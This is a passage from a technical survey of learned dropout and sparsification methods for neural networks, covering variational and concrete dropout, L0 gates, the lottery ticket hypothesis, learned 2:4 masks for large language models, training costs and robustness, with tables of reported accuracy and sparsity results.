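| Variational dropout | Normal noise on units or weights | Weights, noise levels | All weights |
| Sparse variational dropout | Normal noise on each weight | Each weight's mean and noise level | Weights with little noise for their size |
| Generalized dropout | Binary mask over units | Weights, one rate per unit | All units, or those rarely off |
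| Beta-Bernoulli dropout | Nearly binary mask over units, and the rates themselves | Weights, a distribution for each rate | Units not almost always off |
| L0 gates | Hard concrete gates | Weights, gate locations | Weights with non-zero gates |

### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that ordinary dropout has a Bayesian interpretation. It treats dropout's random masks as an approximate posterior, in which a unit's outgoing weights either all keep their trained values or are all zero. Minimising the usual training error plus a penalty on squared weights then approximately maximises the ELBO of a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions.

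This interpretation leaves training unchanged but suggests another way to use the trained network. In Monte Carlo dropout, the user keeps dropout on after training, runs the same input many times, and averages the outputs. The spread of the outputs indicates how uncertain the model is. Gal and Ghahramani tried this on carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii, predicting a value far outside the training data. The ordinary network with scaled weights predicted an implausible value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also predicted an implausible value, but the wide spread of its outputs showed that the prediction was uncertain.

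Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Network Sparsification with Dependent Variational Beta-Bernoulli Dropout* that the prior in this interpretation covers only the weights, and that the mask appears only in the approximation. The mask therefore doesn't represent a belief about which units the task needs, and a dropout rate of 0.5 applies equally to a crucial unit and a useless one. Under a spike-and-slab prior, the gate is part of the model, so the data can raise or lower its inclusion probability.

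Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, showed that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between dropout's approximate posterior and a normal prior is undefined, because the posterior puts all its probability on exact values and the prior gives any exact value a probability of zero. The usual remedies, such as adding a little noise, lead in the limit to a different objective. Spike-and-slab approximations avoid the problem because the prior also has a spike at zero and the slab has a positive width.

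### Learning one rate per layer

A network's uncertainty about the right function should fall as its training data grows, but with a fixed dropout rate, the network can reduce that uncertainty only by shrinking its weights. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) therefore makes the rate trainable. It gives each layer one rate and uses the binary concrete relaxation to compute that rate's gradient.

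The term they add for each unit favours high entropy, a measure of randomness:

−d log d − (1 − d) log(1 − d)

The entropy is 0.69 nats at a rate of 0.5 and 0.33 nats at a rate of 0.1. Maximising it is the same as minimising a gate's divergence from a prior inclusion probability of 0.5. The only term that discourages keeping a unit on is a penalty on its squared weights.

The L0 objective instead drops the gate's divergence and adds a fixed penalty for each open gate. It therefore favours rates of 0 or 1, while concrete dropout can learn rates in between.

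Because the entropy term doesn't grow with the dataset, more data weakens its influence. When Gal and colleagues fitted a noisy straight line, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 with 10 data points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. On handwritten digits, concrete dropout matched the accuracy of hand-tuned dropout. On labelling the pixels of road scenes, it scored 67.4 for overlap with the correct labels, against 67.2 for hand-tuned dropout and 65.8 without dropout. Its main practical benefits were better calibration on the road scenes and not having to search for a good rate. Concrete dropout learns a single rate for each layer, so it can't be used to choose which units to remove.

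### Learning the noise on each weight

Gaussian dropout replaces the binary mask with normal noise that has a mean of 1 and a variance of α = d/(1 − d), matching the mean and variance of a rescaled binary mask with drop rate d. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, interpret this noise as an approximate posterior in which a weight with trained value θ has the distribution N(θ, αθ²).

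This interpretation matches ordinary Gaussian dropout at a fixed noise level only if the divergence from the prior does not depend on θ. Kingma and colleagues showed that only the log-uniform prior, with density proportional to 1/|w|, meets this requirement. Maximising the ELBO can then set α for each layer, unit or weight.

When Kingma and colleagues tested learned noise on handwritten digits, it matched or beat fixed dropout at every network size. The gain was largest for small networks, where fixed dropout removed too much and the learned rates were much lower. A version that divided the divergence by 3 did best. None of these versions pruned anything, partly because the researchers capped α at 1, equivalent to a dropout rate of 0.5, since noisy gradients made training difficult above that level.

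Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed the cap and gave every weight its own α. They also rewrote the noisy weight as

w = θ + σε, with ε ~ N(0, 1) and σ² = αθ²

In the original form, the gradient for θ contains the random factor 1 + √α × ε, whose standard deviation is about 4.5 at α = 20. In the new form, σ is a separate parameter, so this factor is always 1.

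The divergence falls as α rises, so minimizing it pushes every weight towards more noise. If a weight matters, noise in it damages the predictions, so training keeps α low. α grows and θ shrinks towards zero if the weight doesn't matter. Molchanov and colleagues remove a weight when log α is above 3. At that threshold, the equivalent dropout rate is about 0.95 and the noise's standard deviation is about 4.5 times the size of the weight.

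Unlike magnitude pruning, this rule can remove a weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 while keeping one with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.001. It also differs from the narrow-spike method of Saha and colleagues, which can keep a weight with a mean of 0 if its standard deviation is large enough.

The network usually needs no fine-tuning after this step, because the removed weights contributed mostly noise. But starting from random weights can remove many connections before training makes them useful. Molchanov and colleagues therefore start from a trained network or phase in the divergence. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2019 benchmark, later included this method.

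Networks trained on random labels with ordinary dropout, at a rate of 0.5 in the fully connected layers, still memorised the labels. Sparse variational dropout removed every weight, so the network made the same prediction for all inputs. Ordinary dropout cannot remove weights this way because its rates are fixed. When sparse variational dropout started from a network that had already memorised the random labels, it could retain them, but the objective was then worse than for the empty network.

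### The dispute over the log-uniform prior

The log-uniform prior is improper, meaning its total probability is infinite. It gives the same probability to the range from 0.001 to 0.01 as to the range from 0.01 to 0.1, and there are infinitely many such ranges between any nonzero weight and zero. An improper prior is sometimes acceptable, because combining it with the data can still produce a valid posterior.

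Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) proved in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* that the method generally has no valid posterior to approximate, so its uncertainty estimates lose their usual meaning. The prior's infinite mass near zero remains in the posterior if the data have a non-zero probability when some weight is zero and that probability changes continuously with the weight. Ordinary networks meet these conditions.

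Cutting off the prior at very small and very large weights makes it proper, but the posterior then depends heavily on the cut-offs. Hron and colleagues illustrate this with a logistic regression that has one weight and one observation. In their formula, limits of 0.001 and 10 on the weight's size give a posterior mean of 0.94, and raising the upper limit to 1,000 increases the mean to 72.

They also defend the method by arguing that the divergence is a finite penalty plus an infinite constant, which doesn't affect training. The penalty depends only on the ratio θ²/σ² and rises with it. Training is therefore a form of penalised maximum likelihood, like the lasso, and can work well without a valid posterior. Users may also scale the penalty freely, as Kingma and colleagues did when they divided it by 3.

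This reply justifies using the method to prune a network, but it means the pruning no longer has a Bayesian explanation. A learned dropout rate of 0.95 for a weight does not mean that the weight has a 5% posterior probability of belonging in the network.

Other researchers replaced the prior. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) uses a two-level prior that keeps the divergence finite. *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) describes a version in which each weight has a normal prior whose variance is learned. The best variance is θ² + σ², which reduces the penalty to

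½ log(1 + θ²/σ²) = −½ log d

A linear regression with one input and known noise shows how strict the method is. If the ordinary estimate of the weight is t standard errors from zero, the dropout rate that optimizes the objective is 1/t², or 1 if t is below 1. A weight estimated at two standard errors from zero therefore gets a rate of 0.25, and a weight estimated at less than one standard error from zero is removed. The log-uniform prior, with the cut-off at log α = 3, gives almost the same threshold, about 1.04 standard errors, so the sparsity doesn't depend on the prior being improper.

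The threshold is lenient, because a useless weight is more than one standard error from zero about 32% of the time by chance, however large the dataset. In the earlier spike-and-slab example, a weight needed to be three standard errors from zero to reach an inclusion probability of 0.5, and that requirement rises with more data. A deep network behaves differently from this regression, and the method can remove most of its weights, but passing the threshold is still weak evidence that a weight is needed.

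### Learning a rate for each unit

Srinivas and Babu (2016), in *Generalized Dropout*, kept the binary masks and gave each unit its own probability of being on. The prior on this probability is a beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters:

- If both parameters are equal and extremely large, every probability stays at 0.5, which is ordinary dropout.
- If both are 1, the prior has no preference.
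- If both are below 1, the prior favours probabilities near 0 or 1, which makes pruning possible.

The third setting shrank a small classifier of digit images from 431,000 parameters to 29,800, while its error rose only from 0.82% to 0.84%. A stronger preference for closed gates left 5,900 parameters and an error of 1.14%. But this setting has a theoretical flaw. The method searches for a single best value of each gate's probability, and the prior density is infinite at 0 and 1, so the objective improves without limit as any probability approaches 0 or 1, whether or not the gate's unit is useful.

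Srinivas and Babu also tested whether learning the dropout rate helps more than fixing it at a good value. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer image classifier had an error of 7.46% without dropout and 6.73% with learned probabilities of keeping each unit, which ended near 0.98. Fixing the probability at 0.98 for every unit gave 6.80%, so nearly all the improvement came from using light dropout rather than from adjusting it for each unit.

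Lee and colleagues learn a distribution for each unit's probability of being on instead of a single value. Under their beta prior, this probability averages about 1 in 10,000, so a unit needs support from the data to stay. After training, they remove units whose expected probability is below 0.001 and multiply each remaining unit's output by its expected probability.

They compared several methods on handwritten digits, starting from the same fully connected architecture. The table gives the median error over three runs and the inputs and hidden units that remained:

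| Method | Error | Inputs and units kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1.63% | 784, 500, 300 |
| Concrete dropout | 1.54% | 784, 500, 300 |
| Generalized dropout | 1.45% | 518, 187, 135 |
| L0 gates | 1.64% | 148, 116, 127 |
| Beta-Bernoulli dropout | 1.59% | 137, 90, 37 |
| Input-dependent beta-Bernoulli dropout | 1.59% | 93, 35, 25 (average) |

Most of the methods can trade size for accuracy, so the rows are not a ranking by accuracy. With a weaker penalty, for example, L0 gates left a larger network with an error of 1.27%. The clearest difference is that concrete dropout learned its dropout rates but kept every unit.

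In the input-dependent version, a unit's probability of being on is its general probability multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor depends on how far the unit's current activity is from its average, with a scale and a shift learned for each unit. If the general probability is 0.9, the scale is 1 and the shift is 0, the unit's probability of being on is 0.45 when its activity is half a standard deviation above average, and almost 0 when its activity is average.

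Lee and colleagues found that lower layers used similar units for all classes, while higher layers used different units for different classes. Skipping the units an image doesn't need can save computation, but a computer must still store every unit that any image might need.

### The comparison on wide residual networks

Louizos and colleagues compared L0 gates with dropout on a wide residual network, a 28-layer image classifier with many feature maps in each layer. They put the gates where the original design used dropout.

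| Network | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 3.89% | 18.85% |
| L0 gates, λ = 0.001 | 3.83% | 18.75% |
| L0 gates, λ = 0.002 | 3.93% | 19.04% |

These gaps are too small to support Louizos and colleagues' conclusion that the gates improved on dropout. Each test set has 10,000 images, so the gated networks with the weaker penalty made 6 fewer mistakes than the dropout networks on CIFAR-10 and 10 fewer on CIFAR-100. When the penalty was doubled, dropout did better on both. The gate results are medians of five runs, while the dropout results come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so the two sets of networks were trained separately, with different code.

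Random variation between runs can easily exceed 0.06 percentage points. Lee and colleagues tested L0 gates on CIFAR-10 with a different network, and the error had a standard deviation of 0.29 points over three runs. Learning the rate was also not the only difference between the wide residual networks. Each gate switched a whole feature map on or off, while the original dropout acted separately at each position in the map.

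The result does support the weaker claim that gates can replace dropout in this network without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Gates also reduce the expected number of calculations during training, which ordinary dropout does not do in practice.

### Gates that stay on after training

Newer methods focus more on saving computation after training. *DynamicGate MLP Conditional Computation via Learned Structural Dropout and Input Dependent Gating* (2026) presents its input-dependent gates as a learned form of dropout. *Switchable Activation Networks* (Ale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses input-dependent gates, which keep switching units off when the network is in use.

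Ale and colleagues warn that accuracy measured with fractional gates can be misleading. Their network can appear almost perfectly accurate while very few gates are above the threshold for staying on, because every unit still contributes and later normalization layers can cancel much of the gates' scaling. A fair comparison with dropout therefore requires first setting the gates below the threshold to exactly zero and recomputing the normalization averages if the network uses them.

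The right baseline also depends on the model. Dropout can hurt language models trained in a single pass over their text, so outperforming dropout on these models would be weak evidence that learned gates are useful. A network trained without dropout would be a better comparison.

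## Accuracy and size compared with other pruning methods

Training learned gates takes more effort than magnitude pruning, so they are worth using only if they produce a more accurate network at the same size. The early evidence came from small networks for handwritten digits, where which method does better depends on how size is counted.

### Four ways to count a digit classifier

Louizos and colleagues compared L0 gates with sparse variational dropout on LeNet-300-100. L0 gates kept 219 of the 784 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 100 units, with an error of 1.4%. Sparse variational dropout kept 512 inputs and hidden layers of 114 and 72 units, with an error of 1.8%.

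The gated network has fewer inputs and units than the sparse variational dropout network, 533 against 698. But it has slightly more possible weights, because the number of possible weights between two layers is the product of their sizes. Sparse variational dropout also removes individual weights between the units it keeps. Molchanov and colleagues reported 98.57% sparsity on this network, which leaves about 3,800 non-zero weights.

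| Method | Error | Inputs and units | Weights if layers are dense | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 gates, one penalty | 1.4% | 533 | 69,266 | up to 69,266 |
| L0 gates, a penalty per layer | 1.8% | 387 | 26,642 | up to 26,642 |
| Sparse variational dropout | 1.8–1.9% | 698 | 67,296 | about 3,800 |
| Magnitude pruning with retraining | 1.6% | not reported | not reported | about 22,000 |

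The 935-weight input-skip network is smaller still, but its error is about 3%.

Computation is a fourth measure. On LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for the same digits, L0 gates with a single penalty and structured Bayesian pruning both had an error of 0.9%. Multiplying out the layer sizes gives about 38,000 weights for the gated network and 85,000 for the other, but the gated network needs about 1.1 million multiplications per image and the other only 0.2 million. A convolutional filter has few weights but applies them at every position in the image, so it adds little to a penalty on weights but a lot to computing time. With stronger penalties on the convolutional layers, L0 gates left about 6,000 weights and 0.4 million multiplications, at an error of 1.0%.

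### The comparison by Gale, Elsen and Hooker

In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker tested these methods on two much larger tasks. One was classifying ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. The other was translating English into German with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They compared L0 gates on single weights, sparse variational dropout, magnitude pruning and random pruning at sparsities from 50% to 98%. They tuned every method extensively and trained each for the same number of steps, running more than 4,000 experiments in total.

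This version of magnitude pruning increases sparsity gradually during training by removing the smallest weights at regular intervals. A removed weight can return if later updates favour it. The weights therefore adapt to the pruning as it happens, like weights trained with learned gates.

On the Transformer, L0 gates and variational dropout gave the best translations at low and moderate sparsity, and magnitude pruning gave the best at high sparsity. Variational dropout consistently did worse than L0 gates and fell behind magnitude pruning from 80% sparsity upwards. Magnitude pruning did best at high sparsity even though it removed the same share of every layer, while the learned methods could prune each layer by a different amount.

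In hundreds of runs on ResNet-50, networks with L0 gates either kept their accuracy and lost no weights, or lost weights and did no better than guessing. Training looked normal until the penalty began to fall, and then accuracy collapsed. Gale and colleagues doubled the training time, started with much higher dropout rates, and changed the temperature and the test-time rule, but none of these helped.

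Gale and colleagues point to a mismatch between the gates sampled in training and the gates used at test time. A connection whose gate was zero in half of the training samples can still be kept at test time, so a network full of such gates would be 50% sparse in training and not sparse at all in use. They saw this happen on the wide residual network that Louizos and colleagues had used for CIFAR-10. Gates on single weights gave a similar sparsity during training, but the final network kept all its weights. When they did get the gates to remove weights, accuracy dropped significantly.

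The original experiments could not have revealed this problem. Louizos and colleagues reported pruned sizes only for the digit networks, and they reported the expected computation during training for the wide residual network. They also gated groups of weights, so the failure with single-weight gates doesn't directly contradict their results.

Sparse variational dropout did much better on ResNet-50. It matched or beat magnitude pruning at most sparsities. With less than 4% of the weights, it kept accuracy above 70%, compared with 76.7% for the full network. It learned to prune the first and last layers less than the others. Magnitude pruning at 98% sparsity in every layer left the first layer only 188 weights, fewer than three per filter.

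Gale and colleagues then set a similar allocation by hand for magnitude pruning. They left the first layer unpruned, limited the last layer to 80% sparsity, and trained for 1.5 times as long. At 80% sparsity, the network reached 76.5% accuracy, 0.17 percentage points below the full network. This version beat variational dropout at all but the highest sparsities and used less computation. The longer training contributed to the gain, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the allocation.

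The researchers concluded that methods with excellent results on small datasets perform inconsistently on large ones. They compared the methods on only two architectures, with one type of binary gate, and they acknowledge that untried settings might work much better. But users have good reason to try magnitude pruning first if the alternative is searching hundreds of settings for a method that might work.

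### Budgets, estimators and schedules

With an L0 penalty, the user sets the penalty for each open gate and finds out the sparsity only after training. ProbMask lets the user set the sparsity directly by limiting the sum of all the gate probabilities. For 90% sparsity in a network with a million weights, the probabilities can add up to at most 100,000. Because the limit applies to the whole network, layers that need more connections can keep a larger share of them than layers that need fewer. The limit tightens gradually, which gives the weights time to adapt.

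BinMask and continuous sparsification reduce the mismatch because their gates are binary or almost binary by the end of training. BinMask reaches high sparsity on image classifiers without a significant loss of accuracy. This suggests that learned masks in general can prune image classifiers well, and that the failure on ResNet-50 came from the hard concrete gate and its schedule.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

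In 2018, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. It holds that a large network with random initial weights contains a small subnetwork that could have reached the same accuracy if trained alone. The subnetwork has to start from the same initial weights that it had in the large network. To find these "winning tickets", they used iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Save the random initial weights.
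2. Train the network.
3. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, such as the smallest 20%.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved initial values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is sparse enough.

Pruning 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves about 11% of the original weights after ten rounds and about 1.2% after twenty. Each round is a complete training run, so the search takes far more compute than training the full network once. The hypothesis still matters for pruning because anyone who knew the mask in advance could train only the small network.

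Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets in small image classifiers, but Gale and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result on ResNet-50 or the Transformer. Subnetworks trained from their original initial weights never matched networks pruned during training. Subnetworks with new random weights fell short too, even with twice as many training steps, and the gap grew with sparsity. Gale and colleagues think the likely reasons are the size of the models and the difficulty of the tasks.

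Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, repeated the search with Bayesian networks. Their networks have no on/off gates. Each weight has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and pruning a weight sets both to zero. They compared three scores for deciding which weights to remove:

- |μ|/σ, which favours weights that are large compared with their uncertainty. Sparse variational dropout ranks weights in the same order.
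- √(μ² + σ²), which favours weights that are large or uncertain. The narrow-spike gates of Saha and colleagues produce this ranking.
- |μ|, which ignores the uncertainty.

Three image classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 through 20 rounds of pruning. The convolutional network VGG11 matched the accuracy of its full version up to about 90% sparsity with every pruning score. ResNet-18 lost accuracy gradually as it became sparser. A small vision transformer became more accurate until half of its weights were removed, then declined above 90% sparsity. The score that favours uncertain weights performed badly on the vision transformer from the start. The other two scores performed similarly, so the mean alone provides most of the useful information.

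Kuhn and colleagues also tested what makes a winning ticket good. In one test, they kept the number of connections in each layer but chose the connections at random. In another, they kept the mask but drew new initial weights. On ResNet-18 and VGG11, either change left accuracy close to that of the winning ticket. Spreading the connections evenly over the layers removed the advantage. On the vision transformer, only the original mask with the original initial weights did well.

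For the convolutional networks, much of the benefit of a good mask comes from how many connections it keeps in each layer. This agrees with what Gale and colleagues found when they protected the first and last layers of ResNet-50. It also explains why crude rankings of connections can compete with careful ones, as long as each layer keeps a sensible number.

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the lottery ticket hypothesis generally holds for Bayesian networks. Their evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where the hypothesis already held for ordinary networks. They leave larger datasets, where Gale and colleagues had failed to confirm it, to future work. On ResNet-18, keeping the trained weights and restarting only the learning-rate schedule gave higher accuracy at every sparsity than resetting the weights to their initial values.

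They also produced a sparse Bayesian network in less time by finding the ticket with ordinary training and using its weights as the starting means. This worked about as well as the full Bayesian search on ResNet-18 and VGG11, but not on the vision transformer. One round on VGG11 took 13 minutes with ordinary training and 72 with Bayesian training. Twenty ordinary rounds and a final Bayesian one would take about 5.5 hours, compared with 24 hours for twenty Bayesian rounds.

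### Pruning whole filters

A pruning method can learn layer widths directly by removing whole filters. *SoU-RHS* (Mouallem Rosa and Arbel, 2026) does this with a horseshoe prior. All the weights of a filter share a multiplier, which is the product of two scales. One scale applies to the whole layer and pulls its filters towards zero. The other is specific to each filter and lets it stay away from zero if the data support it.

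A horseshoe prior has no spike at exactly zero, so it tends to leave useless filters small but still active. To separate these from useful filters more clearly, Mouallem Rosa and Arbel multiply the divergence term for the filter-specific scales by 10⁻⁹, which almost removes it. Training then settles on nearly a single value for each scale, while the weights keep their full uncertainty. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (Mouallem Rosa, Arbel and Nguyen, 2026) introduced the technique. On CIFAR-100, after pruning from 1,536 filters to 426, the ordinary horseshoe fell to 0.5% accuracy, while the modified method kept 62.8%.

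The table shows the filters kept and the accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three starting sizes. Group lasso, the comparison method, penalises the overall size of each filter's weights.

| Filters at start | SoU-RHS | Group lasso, strong | Group lasso, weak | Ordinary network, unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 202 (86.9%) | 282 (81.7%) | 445 (85.3%) | 768 (87.7%) |
| 1,536 | 205 (87.0%) | 274 (82.9%) | 467 (86.0%) | 1,536 (89.5%) |
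| 3,072 | 209 (87.3%) | 271 (83.0%) | 471 (85.8%) | 3,072 (89.9%) |

SoU-RHS produced the smallest network on all four datasets tested, and its networks were much better calibrated than the ordinary networks in nearly every case. Mouallem Rosa and Arbel interpret the stable filter counts as a sign that the method finds a structure suited to the data, but the strong group lasso was almost as stable on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, SoU-RHS kept between 509 and 594 filters depending on the starting size, and the widest starting network had the lowest accuracy.

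The accuracy comparison is uneven because the Bayesian networks were trained for 4,000 passes through the data and the others for 500. The SoU-RHS accuracies also use an average over 100 sampled networks. For the middle row of the table, running all 100 takes about twice as much computation as running the unpruned network once. Running only ten takes about a fifth as much computation as the unpruned network, and accuracy is then 2.8 percentage points below the unpruned network's instead of 2.5.

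The small architecture is also less useful for ordinary training. When Mouallem Rosa and Arbel retrained the CIFAR-10 architecture from scratch, an ordinary network reached 80.9% accuracy and SoU-RHS reached 84.9%. They didn't test on/off gates, so their results don't show whether a horseshoe or a spike-and-slab prior gives better widths.

### Learned masks for language models

Retraining the weights of a large language model takes a lot of computation, so many pruning methods for these models leave the weights frozen and choose only the mask. *MaskLLM* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) learned such masks for models with up to 15 billion parameters. It used 2:4 sparsity, which keeps exactly two weights in every block of four consecutive ones. Recent NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) can run this pattern faster than a full matrix.

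Each block has six possible masks. MaskLLM learns a probability for each mask and samples from them using a version of the binary concrete relaxation that handles more than two options. After training, it gives each block the most probable mask. LLaMA-2 7B has about 1.6 billion blocks, so MaskLLM trains about 9.6 billion numbers to choose the masks, which is more than the model's 7 billion parameters.

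The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Wanda ranks weights by their size times the typical size of their input. SparseGPT uses second derivatives to choose which weights to remove, then adjusts the rest.

| Method, 2:4 sparsity | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.12 | 4.57 |
| MaskLLM | 6.72 | 5.85 |
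| SparseGPT | 10.42 | 8.20 |
| Wanda | 11.29 | 8.47 |
| Magnitude pruning | 54.71 | 8.32 |

Here the learned masks clearly beat every ranking method, unlike in the comparison by Gale and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably due to the frozen weights, which can't compensate for a poor choice of connections the way weights still in training can. MaskLLM also trained for 2,000 steps on 512,000 text samples, while the ranking methods did no training and used a few hundred samples at most. More data would not have helped SparseGPT, which stopped improving at 256 samples. A stricter test would give magnitude pruning followed by retraining the same computing budget as MaskLLM.

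Ranking weights by magnitude still improved MaskLLM's result. On LLaMA-2 7B, MaskLLM reached a perplexity of 9.12 when it started from random probabilities and 6.77 when it started from the magnitude-pruning mask, which gives 54.71 on its own. Fang and colleagues also added a term that rewards large remaining weights. Because the weights are frozen, this term favours masks that keep the larger ones, as magnitude pruning does.

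Pruning with masks for a single subject caused almost no loss in performance. With masks trained separately for eight kinds of text, including French and C# code, a model with 2 billion parameters had an average perplexity of 7.39 on those texts, compared with 7.42 for the unpruned model and 10.61 with a general mask. Half of the weights in the pruned layers can therefore be unnecessary for one subject even though the model needs many of them for others.

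Later methods mainly reduce the resources needed to learn the masks. *ProxSparse* (2025) replaces sampling with a penalty that gradually pushes each block towards the 2:4 pattern. *MaskPro* (2025) and *Reservoir of Importance* (Dinh, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reduce the memory needed. *Reservoir of Importance* gives each weight one score and chooses which weights to keep by sampling without replacement. This takes four numbers per block instead of six for the 2:4 pattern, and eight instead of 70 for a pattern that keeps four weights out of eight.

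Dinh and colleagues compared the methods on small Qwen2.5 models with 2:4 sparsity. The table gives average accuracy on seven reasoning and reading tests.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 56.3% | 63.7% |
| Reservoir of Importance | 50.6% | 55.0% |
| MaskLLM | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| ProxSparse | 47.5% | 51.6% |
| SparseGPT | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| Wanda | 45.3% | 50.2% |
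| Magnitude pruning | 33.7% | 37.4% |

The new method is about as accurate as MaskLLM, so its advantage is that it saves memory. All the methods lose a lot of accuracy, and even the best fall 6 to 9 percentage points below the unpruned models.

A 2:4 pattern also forces every pruned layer to exactly 50% sparsity, which rules out the uneven allocation across layers that helped elsewhere. *GroupMask* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead puts one gate on each group of 256 consecutive weights and sets a single sparsity budget for the whole model. A small auxiliary network generates the gates for all layers, and training makes the pruned model's predictions match the full model's.

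Li and colleagues tested the effect of the shared budget on LLaMA-2 7B. With every layer held at 50% sparsity, perplexity was 10.02. When the layers could split the same total budget unevenly, perplexity fell to 8.30, and average accuracy on six tests rose from 45.5% to 49.6%. The learned masks kept 57% of the weights in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and 37% in the attention layers. This is good evidence for a global budget, although it comes from a single model.

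Without the auxiliary network, the same kind of gates, trained directly from random starting values, reached only 40.3% accuracy. MaskLLM's dependence on a good starting mask points to the same difficulty of setting millions or billions of independent gates in only a few thousand training steps.

Li and colleagues left MaskLLM out of their comparison because it used 1,280 GPU-hours on this model, while GroupMask used about 3.7. But at the same sparsity, MaskLLM's perplexity of 6.72 is much better than GroupMask's 8.30. MaskLLM's extra computation, its finer pattern or both could explain the difference.

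### Training costs

Magnitude pruning trains one number per weight, the weight itself. Learned methods train more numbers, and the additional cost in time varies widely:

| Method | Numbers trained per weight | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| L0 gates on single weights | 2 | 1.24 times as long as magnitude pruning (Transformer) |
| Sparse variational dropout | 2 | 1.65 times as long (Transformer), over twice the memory (ResNet-50) |
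| Bayesian lottery tickets | 2 | 3 to 6 times as long as ordinary training |
| Spike-and-slab gates | 3 | depends on the estimator |
| MaskLLM, 2:4 | 1.5, with weights frozen | 1,280 GPU-hours (LLaMA-2 7B) |
| Reservoir of Importance, 2:4 | 1, with weights frozen | two-thirds of MaskLLM's mask parameters |

Memory can matter more than the number of operations. With variational dropout, ResNet-50 no longer fitted on the eight processors that Gale and colleagues used for the other methods, so they used 32, and training took 9.75 hours. Magnitude pruning on 32 processors took 3.15 hours for the same number of passes through the data.

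Tuning multiplies the compute needed. For L0 gates on ResNet-50, Gale and colleagues tried 20 penalty strengths with each of four starting dropout rates and four combinations of other penalties. Variational dropout was sensitive to the starting log variance of its noise. Starting at −10 hurt accuracy, −20 gave no sparsity, and −15 worked. Magnitude pruning also needs a schedule, but it always reaches the requested sparsity, as do methods with a fixed budget or a fixed pattern, such as ProbMask and MaskLLM.

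### Why scattered zeros often save no time

A GPU is fast because it reads weights in long, regular blocks and multiplies many of them at once. If the zeros are scattered, each block contains some nonzero weights, so the GPU has to read and multiply the whole block. Skipping individual zeros requires looking up the positions of the nonzero weights, and this irregular access can take longer than the skipped multiplications would have. A network with 90% sparsity may therefore run no faster than the full network.

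Removing whole units or filters avoids the problem. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that needs special hardware. Fang and colleagues found that it made LLaMA-2 7B 1.4 times as fast and cut memory by 27%, although it removes half of the weights in the pruned layers.

Pruning weights in larger groups speeds up computation less than you would expect from their regular shape. Li and colleagues wrote their own GPU program for group sparsity and timed it on one matrix multiplication from LLaMA-2 with groups of 64 weights. It was 1.09 times as fast as the standard program for full matrices at 50% sparsity and 1.88 times as fast at 90%, although skipping 90% of the work could ideally make it ten times as fast. They haven't yet measured the speed of a whole model. *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (2026) presents SNACK, a system that runs truly sparse networks on GPUs instead of full matrices with a mask applied.

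## Robustness to noise, attack and changed data

A pruned network can match the full network on a standard test set and still do worse under harder conditions. Researchers use the word "robustness" for four different properties:

- tolerance of random noise in the input
- resistance to adversarial changes, which an attacker chooses in order to cause an error
- reliability when the data shift, for example to foggy photographs or to cases where a misleading correlation in the training set no longer holds
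- tolerance of lost units or connections inside the network

A network can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose 100 inputs all carry the same measurement. A dense unit averages them with weights of 0.01, and a sparse unit uses only one of them, with a weight of 1. Both compute the same sum until something goes wrong:

| Disturbance | Error of the dense unit | Error of the sparse unit |
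|---|---|---|
| Independent noise on every input, standard deviation 0.1 | typically 0.01 | typically 0.1 |
| An attacker shifts every input by up to 0.1 | up to 0.1 | up to 0.1 |
| Ten of the inputs read 1 too high in new data | 0.1 | 1 if its input is one of the ten, otherwise 0 |
| One of the unit's connections fails | 1% of the signal | the whole signal |

Averaging protects against noise and lost connections, but not against an attacker who can change all the inputs at once. If the other 99 inputs carried no information, a unit that ignored them would tolerate noise better than one that used them.

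No study appears to compare learned gates, dropout and magnitude pruning on any of these properties using the same network and data. The evidence comes from narrower comparisons, often between a sparse and a dense network that also differ in other ways.

### Random input noise

Sparsity should help against noise when some inputs are useless, such as the pixels near the edge of a digit image that are always blank in training. The data provide no information about the weights from these pixels, so in a dense Bayesian network those weights keep their prior distribution. On clean images they multiply zeros and have no effect, but they pass on any noise in the blank pixels. Under a spike-and-slab prior, most of these weights are exactly zero.

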